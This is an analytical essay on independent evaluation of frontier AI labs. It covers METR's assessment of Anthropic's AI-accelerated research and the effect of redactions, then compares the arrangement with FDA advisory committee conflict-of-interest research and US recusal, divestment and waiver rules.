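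The team did not fully agree. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions internal disagreements and uncertainty, and a German version of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* attributes the estimate of about two to most of the project's staff. METR made the estimate more credible by admitting this. But readers can't judge who had the better argument, because much of the evidence under dispute is secret.

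### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic allowed publication of METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR published a summary instead. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

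Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said Anthropic did not reveal exactly what was driving the speedup because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

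The safety argument for redaction is reasonable. If a lab has discovered how to make AI improve itself quickly, nobody who fears the result should want the method in a public report. But labs will be able to make this argument in almost every dispute about recursive self-improvement, because the best evidence that a lab has sped up its research is likely to be a description of how it did so. The lab also has a commercial interest in the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular case.

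Redaction can make a well-founded finding look weak. Suppose an evaluator sees all the evidence and a reader sees only what is published, and both start with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that a system has crossed a threshold. The published evidence is twice as likely if the system has crossed as if it has not, so it raises the odds to 1 to 2 (about 33%). The redacted evidence is independent of the published evidence and six times as likely after a crossing, so it raises the evaluator's odds to 3 to 1 (75%). If the law requires a halt once a crossing is more likely than not, the evaluator will call for one, but the reader will think the case too weak. A lab that wanted to resist the halt could truthfully say that the public evidence did not support it.

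In the German version, METR acknowledges that the public can't assess the evidence and has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. METR's right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material was still valuable, because readers would otherwise have thought the findings rested on the benchmark analysis alone.

Redactions are not always this heavy. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That subject may be easier to discuss in public, because evidence that an agent might misbehave reveals less about how to build a better one.

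A lab can also leave evidence out of its own report instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving that material out was appropriate.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic had argued in the February report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a May 2026 review, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

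METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision, telling readers to rely on the first. If METR had published only the second review, readers would not have seen how weak the original argument was.

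METR's second case concerns Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said in it that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR saw both the public report and a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

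"Plausible" is weaker than "probable", so METR's judgment might well be enough under a rule that called for a halt at a 10% probability, but would not be under one that required a crossing to be more likely than not. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that from her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

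The disagreement may partly come from comparing different things. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with its pace in an earlier period, whereas Anthropic, in its August statement, compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Anthropic would then be moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is short of doubling. Counting any help that AI gave in the earlier period would raise this figure. A law that sets a threshold for acceleration would have to specify the comparison. Otherwise, a lab and an evaluator could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the lab had crossed the threshold.

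METR also published its opinion about the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October. If METR had found an undisputed threshold crossing and a law had required a halt, the order would have come after the lab had built more models. Delay can help a lab even if it cooperates fully, because requesting data, interviewing staff and negotiating redactions all take weeks.

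### How unwelcome the findings were

METR depended on Anthropic for all its evidence but still said publicly that the company had understated an important risk indicator. A company worried only about its image would have preferred to avoid that finding, which was published in the month when Anthropic planned its initial public offering, possibly the largest ever.

But Anthropic also had reasons to welcome the main estimate. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged labs to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Independent evidence of rapid acceleration strengthened Amodei's argument. Some investors may also have liked to read that Anthropic was improving its products twice as fast as before.

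The estimate was also close to Anthropic's own. About six weeks earlier, the company had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its technical report on Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models.

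The May review is in some ways better evidence of METR's independence, because a miscounted survey answer embarrasses a lab without helping its case for a slowdown. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, so neither shows what would happen if METR concluded that a lab had to stop and the lab strongly disagreed.

### The next invitation

A lab can bias its evaluations over time without influencing any evaluator, by choosing whom to invite back. Suppose ten evaluators could do the work, and their standards never change. On ambiguous evidence, five strict ones would report that a model had crossed a capability threshold and the other five would not. The lab picks one at random, keeps it if it reports no crossing, and permanently replaces it if it does. The chance of a reported crossing is 50% in the first year. It falls to about 22% in the second, because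 the lab would have to pick a strict evaluator first and then another from the remaining nine, only four of which are strict. In the third year it is about 8%.

Anthropic has not treated METR this way so far. After the critical review in May, it gave METR the data for the acceleration assessment, and on October 15 it announced that METR would get more access. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from the assessment METR published in November.

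The publication terms are better too, at least on paper. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Reports differ on whether customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are withheld from METR (CNA) or are grounds for redaction (UA.News). The difference matters because METR can't weigh evidence it never saw, whereas it can tell readers about evidence it saw and had to leave out. None of the three categories obviously covers figures on what is speeding up Anthropic's research, so if Anthropic interprets them narrowly, METR could publish some of the kind of evidence it had to omit in November.

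The labs held most of the power in the negotiation that produced these terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR is the only evaluator on Anthropic's highest tier of access. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those on the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and may publish only with Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, which is on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after that review, so SecureBio has something to gain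 from a review that Anthropic likes. There may still be a good reason to start with a trial, since an evaluator has to show that it can protect dangerous information.

OpenAI has promised a similar approach to embedded evaluators, and in November 2026 it reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The list of partners doesn't establish that OpenAI has matched Anthropic's commitment to METR, because a lab can give its partners different publication rights. SecureBio and METR are both partners of Anthropic, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish and METR does not. If OpenAI's agreements let it block publication, they would fall well short of Anthropic's commitment to METR.

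### Bank examiners and Boeing

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR has a desk at Anthropic because the company agreed to provide one. An American bank cannot choose its examiners, refuse them its records or end the supervision when it dislikes their conclusions.

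A less flattering comparison comes from aviation, where the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let Boeing employees do part of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing made the aircraft's automatic nose-down system more powerful during development, but the FAA staff deciding how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In its final report on the aircraft (2020), the US House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator had failed to pass on what they knew.

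METR's staff are in a better position than those employees, because Anthropic doesn't pay their salaries or decide their promotions. But METR can only publish an objection, whereas a Boeing employee acting for the FAA could refuse to approve a design. The closer parallel to AI evaluation is that the FAA did not know about the change. It had the legal power to stop the aircraft, but it could not act on a danger that Boeing had not disclosed.

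## How advisory committees with industry-linked members have voted

The Federal Aviation Administration could not judge a change that Boeing had kept from it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more information, because a company must submit its trial results before it can sell a new drug. The FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to discuss those results in public and vote on the drug. The FDA publishes transcripts that include the votes and many of the members' financial ties. Researchers can therefore compare how members with and without industry ties judged the same evidence, which nobody can yet do for AI evaluators.

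### Who sits on a committee and what it decides

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress. The two that deal with opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members. Most are specialists in fields such as anaesthesiology, epidemiology and statistics, and one represents consumers. A non-voting member may represent industry, although the FDA announced in April 2025 that it would remove these representatives where the law allowed. The FDA also appoints temporary members for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. The FDA can therefore choose about half of a typical panel after it knows which drug the panel will judge.

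Before a meeting, members fill in a confidential form about their investments, jobs, grants and consulting work, and the interests of their spouses and dependent children. FDA staff then exclude anyone with a conflict or let them take part under a legal waiver, which the agency must publish. At the 17 most recent meetings of the opioid committees, the FDA excluded members 15 times and granted one waiver. Seven times it admitted someone whose ties created only an appearance of bias, and it does not publish those decisions. GAO also found that the FDA had not issued final guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts more than 13 years after a law required the guidance.

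At an FDA advisory committee meeting, the company and FDA staff present their evidence, members of the public may speak, and the committee usually votes on a question such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions and found that they matched 88% of the time. The agency may often find its advisers convincing, but Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may just be good at predicting what the agency already intends, or that the agency may set up a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

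### What happens if the conflicted members leave

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), the first large study of conflicts and votes, examined the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Peter Lurie and his colleagues worked at the consumer group Public Citizen, which had earlier threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers, so the researchers had a position in the debate.

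The researchers could analyse yes-or-no votes on a specific drug from 76 meetings. They recounted these votes without the people who had a conflict of interest. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight. No recount turned a majority for the drug into a majority against it, or the reverse.

Lurie and colleagues then looked at individual votes. They could use only 23 meetings, because the comparison required a split vote and at least one member with a conflict. For each meeting, they divided the share of conflicted members who voted for the drug by the share of other members who did. The weighted average of these ratios was 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 60% of members without a conflict supported a drug, about 66% of members with one would. Lurie and colleagues wrote that this made the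 *meeting* 10% more likely to favour the drug. That is a mistake, because the ratio describes individual members, and their own recount had not changed the result of any meeting.

The oddest finding was that people with ties to a *competitor* of the drug's maker were more likely to support the drug, with a ratio of 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28). The researchers checked this by simulating these people's votes 100,000 times, using the approval rate among colleagues without ties at the same meeting. The real members cast 36 favourable votes, while the simulated members cast 29.5 on average, and chance alone would usually produce between 23.5 and 34.5. For ties to the drug's own maker, the ratio was 0.74, but only 11 meetings contributed to it and the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so it is consistent with a substantial bias in either direction.

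A member who cared only about the value of her ties should have voted against a competitor's drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened people with ties to the drug's maker more strictly, or that anyone who works with drug companies may be more favourable to the industry in general. If the second explanation is right, a tie partly reflects the member's outlook. An AI expert with shares in one lab might be lenient towards every lab, in which case adding shareholders of a rival lab to the panel would not offset the bias.

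The study relied on what members chose to declare, because the FDA refused a request for the forms. It also couldn't account for other influences on a vote, such as a forceful chair or press coverage. Lurie later worked for the FDA and then joined CSPI, a consumer group. In testimony published by CSPI (2024), he described the relationship as small and urged the FDA to keep formal votes, which all of this research required.

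### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered meetings from 1997 to 2011, at which 1,379 members cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

She reported that members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting favourably of members with no ties (*p* = 0.03). Odds are the probability of a favourable vote divided by the probability of an unfavourable one, so this ratio would raise a 50% chance of a favourable vote to about 60%. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which she could not distinguish from no effect (*p* = 0.48).

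The largest effect was for members who had served on advisory boards for the sponsor and no competitor. Their odds ratio for voting in the sponsor's favor was 4.97 (*p* = 0.005), which would raise a 50% chance of such a vote to about 83%. Genevieve Kanter, as she now signs her work, gave a similar figure at a conference covered in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, saying that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the chance from 50% to 85%. The Milbank Quarterly's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, adds that members paid to speak only for the sponsor also tended to favor it. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were slightly inclined to vote against the sponsor.

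Ties to more companies went with less bias, possibly because a consultant with five clients can risk annoying one of them and may have more of a reputation to lose. Sponsors may choose advisory board members who already think the drug is promising. Those people would probably have voted for it anyway, and voting records can't separate this selection from the effect of the money. Kanter also tested many kinds of tie, so one could stand out by luck, though that is less likely for a result as strong as the one for advisory boards.

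An AI panel might include an academic who sits on one lab's advisory board and an evaluator who works with four labs. Kanter's evidence suggests that the academic is the bigger concern, at least if the panel is judging that lab's model. The comparison with drug committees fails if the panel's decision could halt the whole industry. A drug committee judges one product, and the sponsor's competitors often gain if it fails. An evaluator who needs access to all the labs has little reason to favour one over another, but may have reason to avoid a finding that would hurt them all.

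### Later studies

Other researchers have not found a consistent effect. In a study for the FDA, the consultancy ERG examined votes from 2001 to 2008, using Lurie's original data among other material, and found no statistically significant relationship between conflicts of interest and votes. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but members with conflicts under a broader measure of ties to drug companies were significantly less likely to.

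*Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of one committee between 1998 and 2018. It found no association between members' ties to the sponsor and their votes, and it cites two other recent studies with the same result. But only 33 of the votes came from members with such a tie. The odds ratio for those members was 1.18, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.39. Kanter's estimate of 1.49 lies well inside that interval, so the study is very weak evidence against it.

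Conflicts of interest became rarer over time in Khan and colleagues' data. About a third of the votes involved a conflict before 2006, compared with about a tenth or fewer afterwards, when no conflicts involved the sponsor. The FDA had tightened its rules in the meantime, so studies of recent meetings may find no bias partly because the agency has already excluded the people most likely to show it.

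Pooling the studies helps with the small samples. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) combined four studies of advisory committees and found that favourable recommendations were 1.20 times as common where there was a financial conflict. The confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.45, just included no effect. Adding clinical guidelines, opinion pieces and review articles raised the ratio to 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44). The reviewers warned that many studies compared documents about different drugs, which may have deserved different recommendations. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

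The evidence is much less mixed for people who speak at the meetings but don't vote. Gentilini and colleagues report that members of the public with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a public speaker to a meeting. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings, at least one committee member representing patients or consumers was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group took money from the sponsor itself. They did not test whether these ties changed any votes. An AI panel that heard from users or civil society groups would also need to check those groups' funding.

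My reading of all this would be too confident if it gave a single number.

Most of the evidence fits the view that members with industry ties lean slightly towards approval on average, and that members tied only to the sponsor lean further, but the second claim depends heavily on Kanter's study.

### Lopsided votes and close ones

Bias among individual members often doesn't change a committee's decision, because members often agree. Suppose 13 members vote 10 to 3 for a drug, and two of the ten would have voted against it without their industry ties. Without those ties, the committee would still have approved it, 8 to 5. If the vote had been 7 to 6, a single biased member would have decided it. Of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed, 34 were unanimous. Gaffney made a similar point in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (2015), which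 reported on an earlier version of Cooper and Golec's work.

In February 2005, an FDA committee voted on whether three painkillers should be on sale despite evidence that they could cause heart attacks. Ten of the 32 voters had ties to the makers. Lurie and colleagues cite the meeting but did not include it in their sample, because it took place after their study period. The New York Times recounted the votes without the ten:

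| Painkiller | Full committee (for–against) | Without the ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13 | 8–12 |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 8–14 |

Removing the votes of the ten industry-linked members made no difference to the result for Celebrex but reversed the results for Bextra and Vioxx. This doesn't prove that money changed their votes, because doctors who treat arthritis every day may value these drugs more and also be more likely to consult for their makers. Despite the committee's votes, the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw it two months later, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

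The pattern was similar in 2021, when a cancer committee reviewed six uses of three immunotherapy drugs that the FDA had approved on preliminary evidence. According to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*, members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep these uses approved more than three-quarters of the time, and other members two-thirds of the time. One of the six results would have been different without the members who had waivers. Lurie's finding that no result changed in his sample therefore does not hold for FDA committees in general.

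A halt panel would probably face more close votes than a drug committee does, because few people would ask for a vote on a system obviously far below the threshold, and the lab would have trouble contesting a finding on one obviously far above it. A small panel also makes ties and one-vote margins more likely. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a meeting on a heart device where the vote tied 3 to 3 and the chair then voted for approval. On a panel like that, the choice of chair could matter more than any other member's shareholdings.

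### Payments after the vote

All of these studies count ties that existed when the members voted. In July 2018, the journalist Charles Piller reported in Science on later payments. He searched a federal database of company payments for doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. Of 107 doctors who had voted, 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the maker of a drug their committee had backed or from a competitor. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

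The FDA's form covers a member's current and recent interests and any the member is negotiating. It does not cover a consulting contract first raised six months after the vote, so a member can fill in the form honestly and still receive the money. Members who have seen companies hire their predecessors may vote in the hope of being hired too, and some patent examiners seem to have acted on a similar hope.

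Piller's figures do not establish that this happened. The FDA wants leading specialists on its committees and drug companies want to work with them too, so many of these doctors would probably have received industry money even if they had never voted on anything. The totals also include money from competitors, who had less reason to reward a favourable vote. A better test would compare how much a drug's maker later paid members who voted for the drug with how much it paid members who voted against it.

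A lab could reward a panel member later in more ways than a drug company can. Besides a job or a grant, it could offer early access to its next model. A researcher might value that access more than a fee, and it would not appear in any database of payments.

### An agency that overruled its committee

A committee can be sceptical and still have no effect. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. After analysing more data, the company said that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial. The other trial still showed no benefit. FDA staff then worked closely with Biogen to interpret the results, and they prepared a joint briefing document for the FDA's advisory committee.

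The committee met in November 2020. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain on whether the successful trial, taken alone, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain. An FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using plaques as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so the members had never voted on that rationale. Three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of Daval and colleagues' study, and David Knopman. Knopman was a prominent critic of the drug, but a rule meant to prevent bias towards the company had kept him from voting because he had worked on one of the trials.

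In an investigation published in December 2022, staff of two House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a single year. They concluded that the collaboration was atypical and that the agency had not documented it properly. The FDA replied that an internal review had found the contacts appropriate. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The case is good evidence of close contact and of a decision that suited the company, but weaker evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, because patient groups were also pressing hard for approval and some officials may sincerely have believed in the drug.

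Daval and colleagues show how this fits the general pattern. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that its committees had voted against, and had declined only five of the 147 they had supported. These figures may overstate the FDA's lean towards industry, because the median delay between a negative vote and approval was 700 days, and companies may have produced better evidence in that time. Within a year of a negative vote, the FDA had approved only eight of 66 drugs. It had also followed committees against companies' wishes, and was sometimes stricter than the committees. After the 2021 cancer meeting, for example, it asked for the withdrawal of two uses of the drug atezolizumab that the committee had voted to keep.

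An agency can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not asking for one. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but 18 in 2021. Control over when an AI panel meets and which questions it answers may matter as much as who sits on it. An official who expected an unwelcome answer about recursive self-improvement could ask the panel about cybersecurity instead.

### Rules that remove the experts

Excluding people with conflicts can lower the quality of a committee. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress effectively barred conflicted members from drug committees, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Approval votes possibly rose because less expert members are worse at spotting problems in a company's evidence, though other things may have changed at the same time.

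In September 2005, an FDA advisory committee had to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. According to Lurie and colleagues, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The members voted 8 to 1 to recommend the drug for use on its own. Within weeks, cardiologists who had reanalysed the trial data reported that patients taking it had about twice the rate of deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and the companies later abandoned it. A cardiologist might have noticed the problem at the meeting. But there are many cardiologists, and the FDA could have looked harder for one without ties.

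In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, the administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone holding an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years, which he argued compromised their independence from the agency. The concern had some basis, since a scientist who hopes to renew a grant may hesitate to criticise the people who award it. But the directive exempted state, tribal and local governments that received grants, and it did not bar scientists funded by the industries the EPA regulates.

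The EPA awards its grants by competition, so the ban forced researchers whom the agency had judged to be among the best in their fields to give up either their grant or their seat. GAO auditors reported in 2019 that the share of academics had fallen by 27 percentage points on the EPA's Science Advisory Board and by 45 points on its Board of Scientific Counselors. The ban was not the only cause, because Pruitt had also declined to renew many members' terms.

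Scientists and environmental groups sued. In February 2020, a federal court in New York ruled that the EPA had given no reasoned explanation for abandoning its earlier practice, and it later struck down the ban. In April 2020, the federal appeals court in Washington also found the directive arbitrary because the agency had not properly explained the change. That June, the EPA said it would not appeal the New York ruling. An agency that gave better reasons might still succeed in excluding its own grant holders, because the judges did not decide that a government may never do so.

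An administration can also change a committee's membership without a conflict rule. In March 2021, Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the committee on air quality, and invited new applications.

Officials could reshape an AI panel in either direction with rules that sound equally neutral. Barring anyone funded by donors worried about AI would remove many of the people who expect to find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, while barring anyone who has used a lab's free access would remove many of those who have tested a frontier model. Before adopting either rule, officials could list the people it would exclude and estimate how the remaining panel's skills and opinions would differ.

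### What changes when the panel judges AI

The FDA can usually replace a cardiologist excluded for a conflict of interest. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 drug committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, and took this as a sign that the agency could assemble largely independent committees if it tried. Few people can judge a frontier model, so an AI panel would lose more expertise with each exclusion.

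Financial ties may also be larger in AI. In Lurie's sample, 70% of the investments with a stated value were worth $25,000 or less, and the FDA automatically excluded people with more than $100,000 in an affected company. A former AI lab employee may own shares worth millions. Because the FDA had already screened out people with the largest interests, the drug studies could badly underestimate the bias of an unscreened shareholder.

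A seven-member panel making two findings a year would need more than 1,100 years to cast the 15,739 votes in Kanter's sample, so a government could not wait to detect bias statistically before correcting the rules.

The burden of proof also differs. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug, so an expert who wants to help the company has to vote for approval in public. Where an AI lab may continue by default, a biased expert could help it just by abstaining or calling the tests inconclusive.

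Drug regulators eventually learn something about their mistakes. Doctors report harm in patients taking an approved drug, as they did with Vioxx. A company whose drug fails can run another trial, and Daval and colleagues list six drugs that a committee first rejected and later supported. An AI panel could retest a halted model as its tests improved, which would catch some false alarms. But if the panel missed that a model had crossed a capability threshold, the mistake might come to light only through the harm it caused.

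## Recusal, divestment and disclosure rules

Conflict-of-interest rules try to prevent bias in advance, because a government may learn too late that experts missed a model crossing a capability threshold. Some rules require *recusal*, where a conflicted expert withdraws from a particular decision, or *divestment*, where she sells or gives up the financial interest. Others require only that she disclose the interest, and let others decide how far to trust her. American federal law combines these approaches and also lets officials grant a *waiver*, permission to take part despite a conflict. The private groups that test frontier models rely mostly on disclosure.

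### Who and what the American law covers

The main American rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code. It applies to employees of the executive branch, including *special government employees*, whom an agency takes on for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. This category would normally include an outside expert who joined a federal panel for a few weeks. It would not include a committee member who represents an industry, or the staff of a private evaluator such as METR. If an agency adopted an evaluator's conclusion as its own, section 208 would bind the official who signed the decision but not the people who had judged the model.

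A covered employee breaks the law if she takes part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that she knows will affect her finances, or those of certain people and organisations connected to her. The effect must be direct and predictable, but it can be small. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the law covers panel members even if the agency can ignore their vote. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

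A *particular matter* is one that focuses on specific parties or on a small, identifiable class of them. Three AI decisions show where the boundary lies:

- Deciding whether one lab's model has crossed a threshold is a particular matter involving specific parties.
- Writing a threshold for the handful of frontier labs has no specific parties, but it is probably still a particular matter, because the class is so small. Ethics lawyers call this a matter of general applicability.
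- Drafting a national strategy on AI and employment affects a large and diverse group, so it isn't a particular matter at all. Someone with millions in AI shares could work on it without a waiver.

Section 208 is therefore weakest while officials are still choosing a general approach, when much of the lobbying would take place.

Section 208 treats the financial interests of certain other people and organisations as the employee's own. These are her spouse, her minor children, her general partners, any organisation where she is an officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has an arrangement about a future job. A professor on a panel therefore has to consider her university's finances as well as her own. An expert negotiating for a job at a lab has to treat the lab's financial interests as hers, even if she owns no shares. The interests of parents, siblings,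 adult children and friends don't count.

Ethics regulations tighten the rule on future jobs. An employee generally has to recuse herself once she has sent the lab her CV or answered its approach about a job with anything other than a refusal. If she sent the CV unprompted and hears nothing for two months, she can take part again.

### Small holdings, funds and waivers

The regulations exempt some investments that are unlikely to influence anyone. An employee may own up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company that is a party to the matter, or up to $25,000 in companies that are affected but aren't parties. In matters of general applicability, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. Shares owned by the employee's spouse and minor children count towards these limits. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their size, while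 holdings in funds that concentrate on an affected industry are exempt only up to $50,000.

The small-holding exemptions cover only publicly traded shares. A researcher with $1,000 of shares in a private lab would need to sell them, recuse herself or get a waiver, while a colleague with $14,000 of shares in a listed lab could vote on that lab's model. The distinction makes some sense, because private shares are hard to value and a small stake can grow quickly. But it also means an expert's legal position could change on the day a lab went public, although her incentives would hardly have changed.

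Divestment can be expensive for experts who serve temporarily as special government employees. Full-time officials who have to sell an asset can often get a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in something that doesn't create a conflict, such as a diversified fund, but special government employees can't. A former lab employee who sold $3 million of shares that had cost her almost nothing would owe about $714,000 at the top federal rate of 23.8%, and many people would decline to serve on a panel for a few weeks on those terms.

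An agency that wants such a person anyway can grant a waiver, under one of two tests. An ordinary employee must first fully disclose the interest. The official who appointed her must then decide, in advance and in writing, that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. The official may compare the interest with her total wealth. A $3 million stake is 0.6% of the assets of someone worth $500 million, but 86% of the assets of someone worth $3.5 million. The comparison makes sense if people care less about money the more they have, but it also makes a rich investor easier to approve than a former engineer with the same shares.

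For a special government employee on a federal advisory committee, the official can instead certify that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict, even if her financial interest is large. The FDA has used this standard for scarce medical specialists, and it would be much easier to meet in AI. If only ten people in the country can interpret a particular test, an agency can make a strong case that it needs each of them, regardless of how many shares they hold.

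Committee members also have an exemption that requires no waiver. They may take part in a matter of general applicability despite an interest from their outside job, as long as the matter affects their employer only as one member of a class. An employee of a large lab might therefore help write a threshold for all labs. She could not rely on the exemption if her lab were the only one close to that threshold, and it would not cover any shares she owned.

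### Former employers and later jobs

An expert who has left a lab and sold her shares no longer has a financial interest in it, so section 208 doesn't apply to her. A separate impartiality rule might apply if a matter involves specific parties and one of them is, for example, an organisation she worked for or advised within the past year, or one where her spouse works. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she can't take part unless her agency authorises it. Breaking this rule is not a crime, and the rule doesn't cover matters of general applicability. A researcher who left a lab last month might therefore need permission to vote on its model but not to help write the threshold that would apply to that model.

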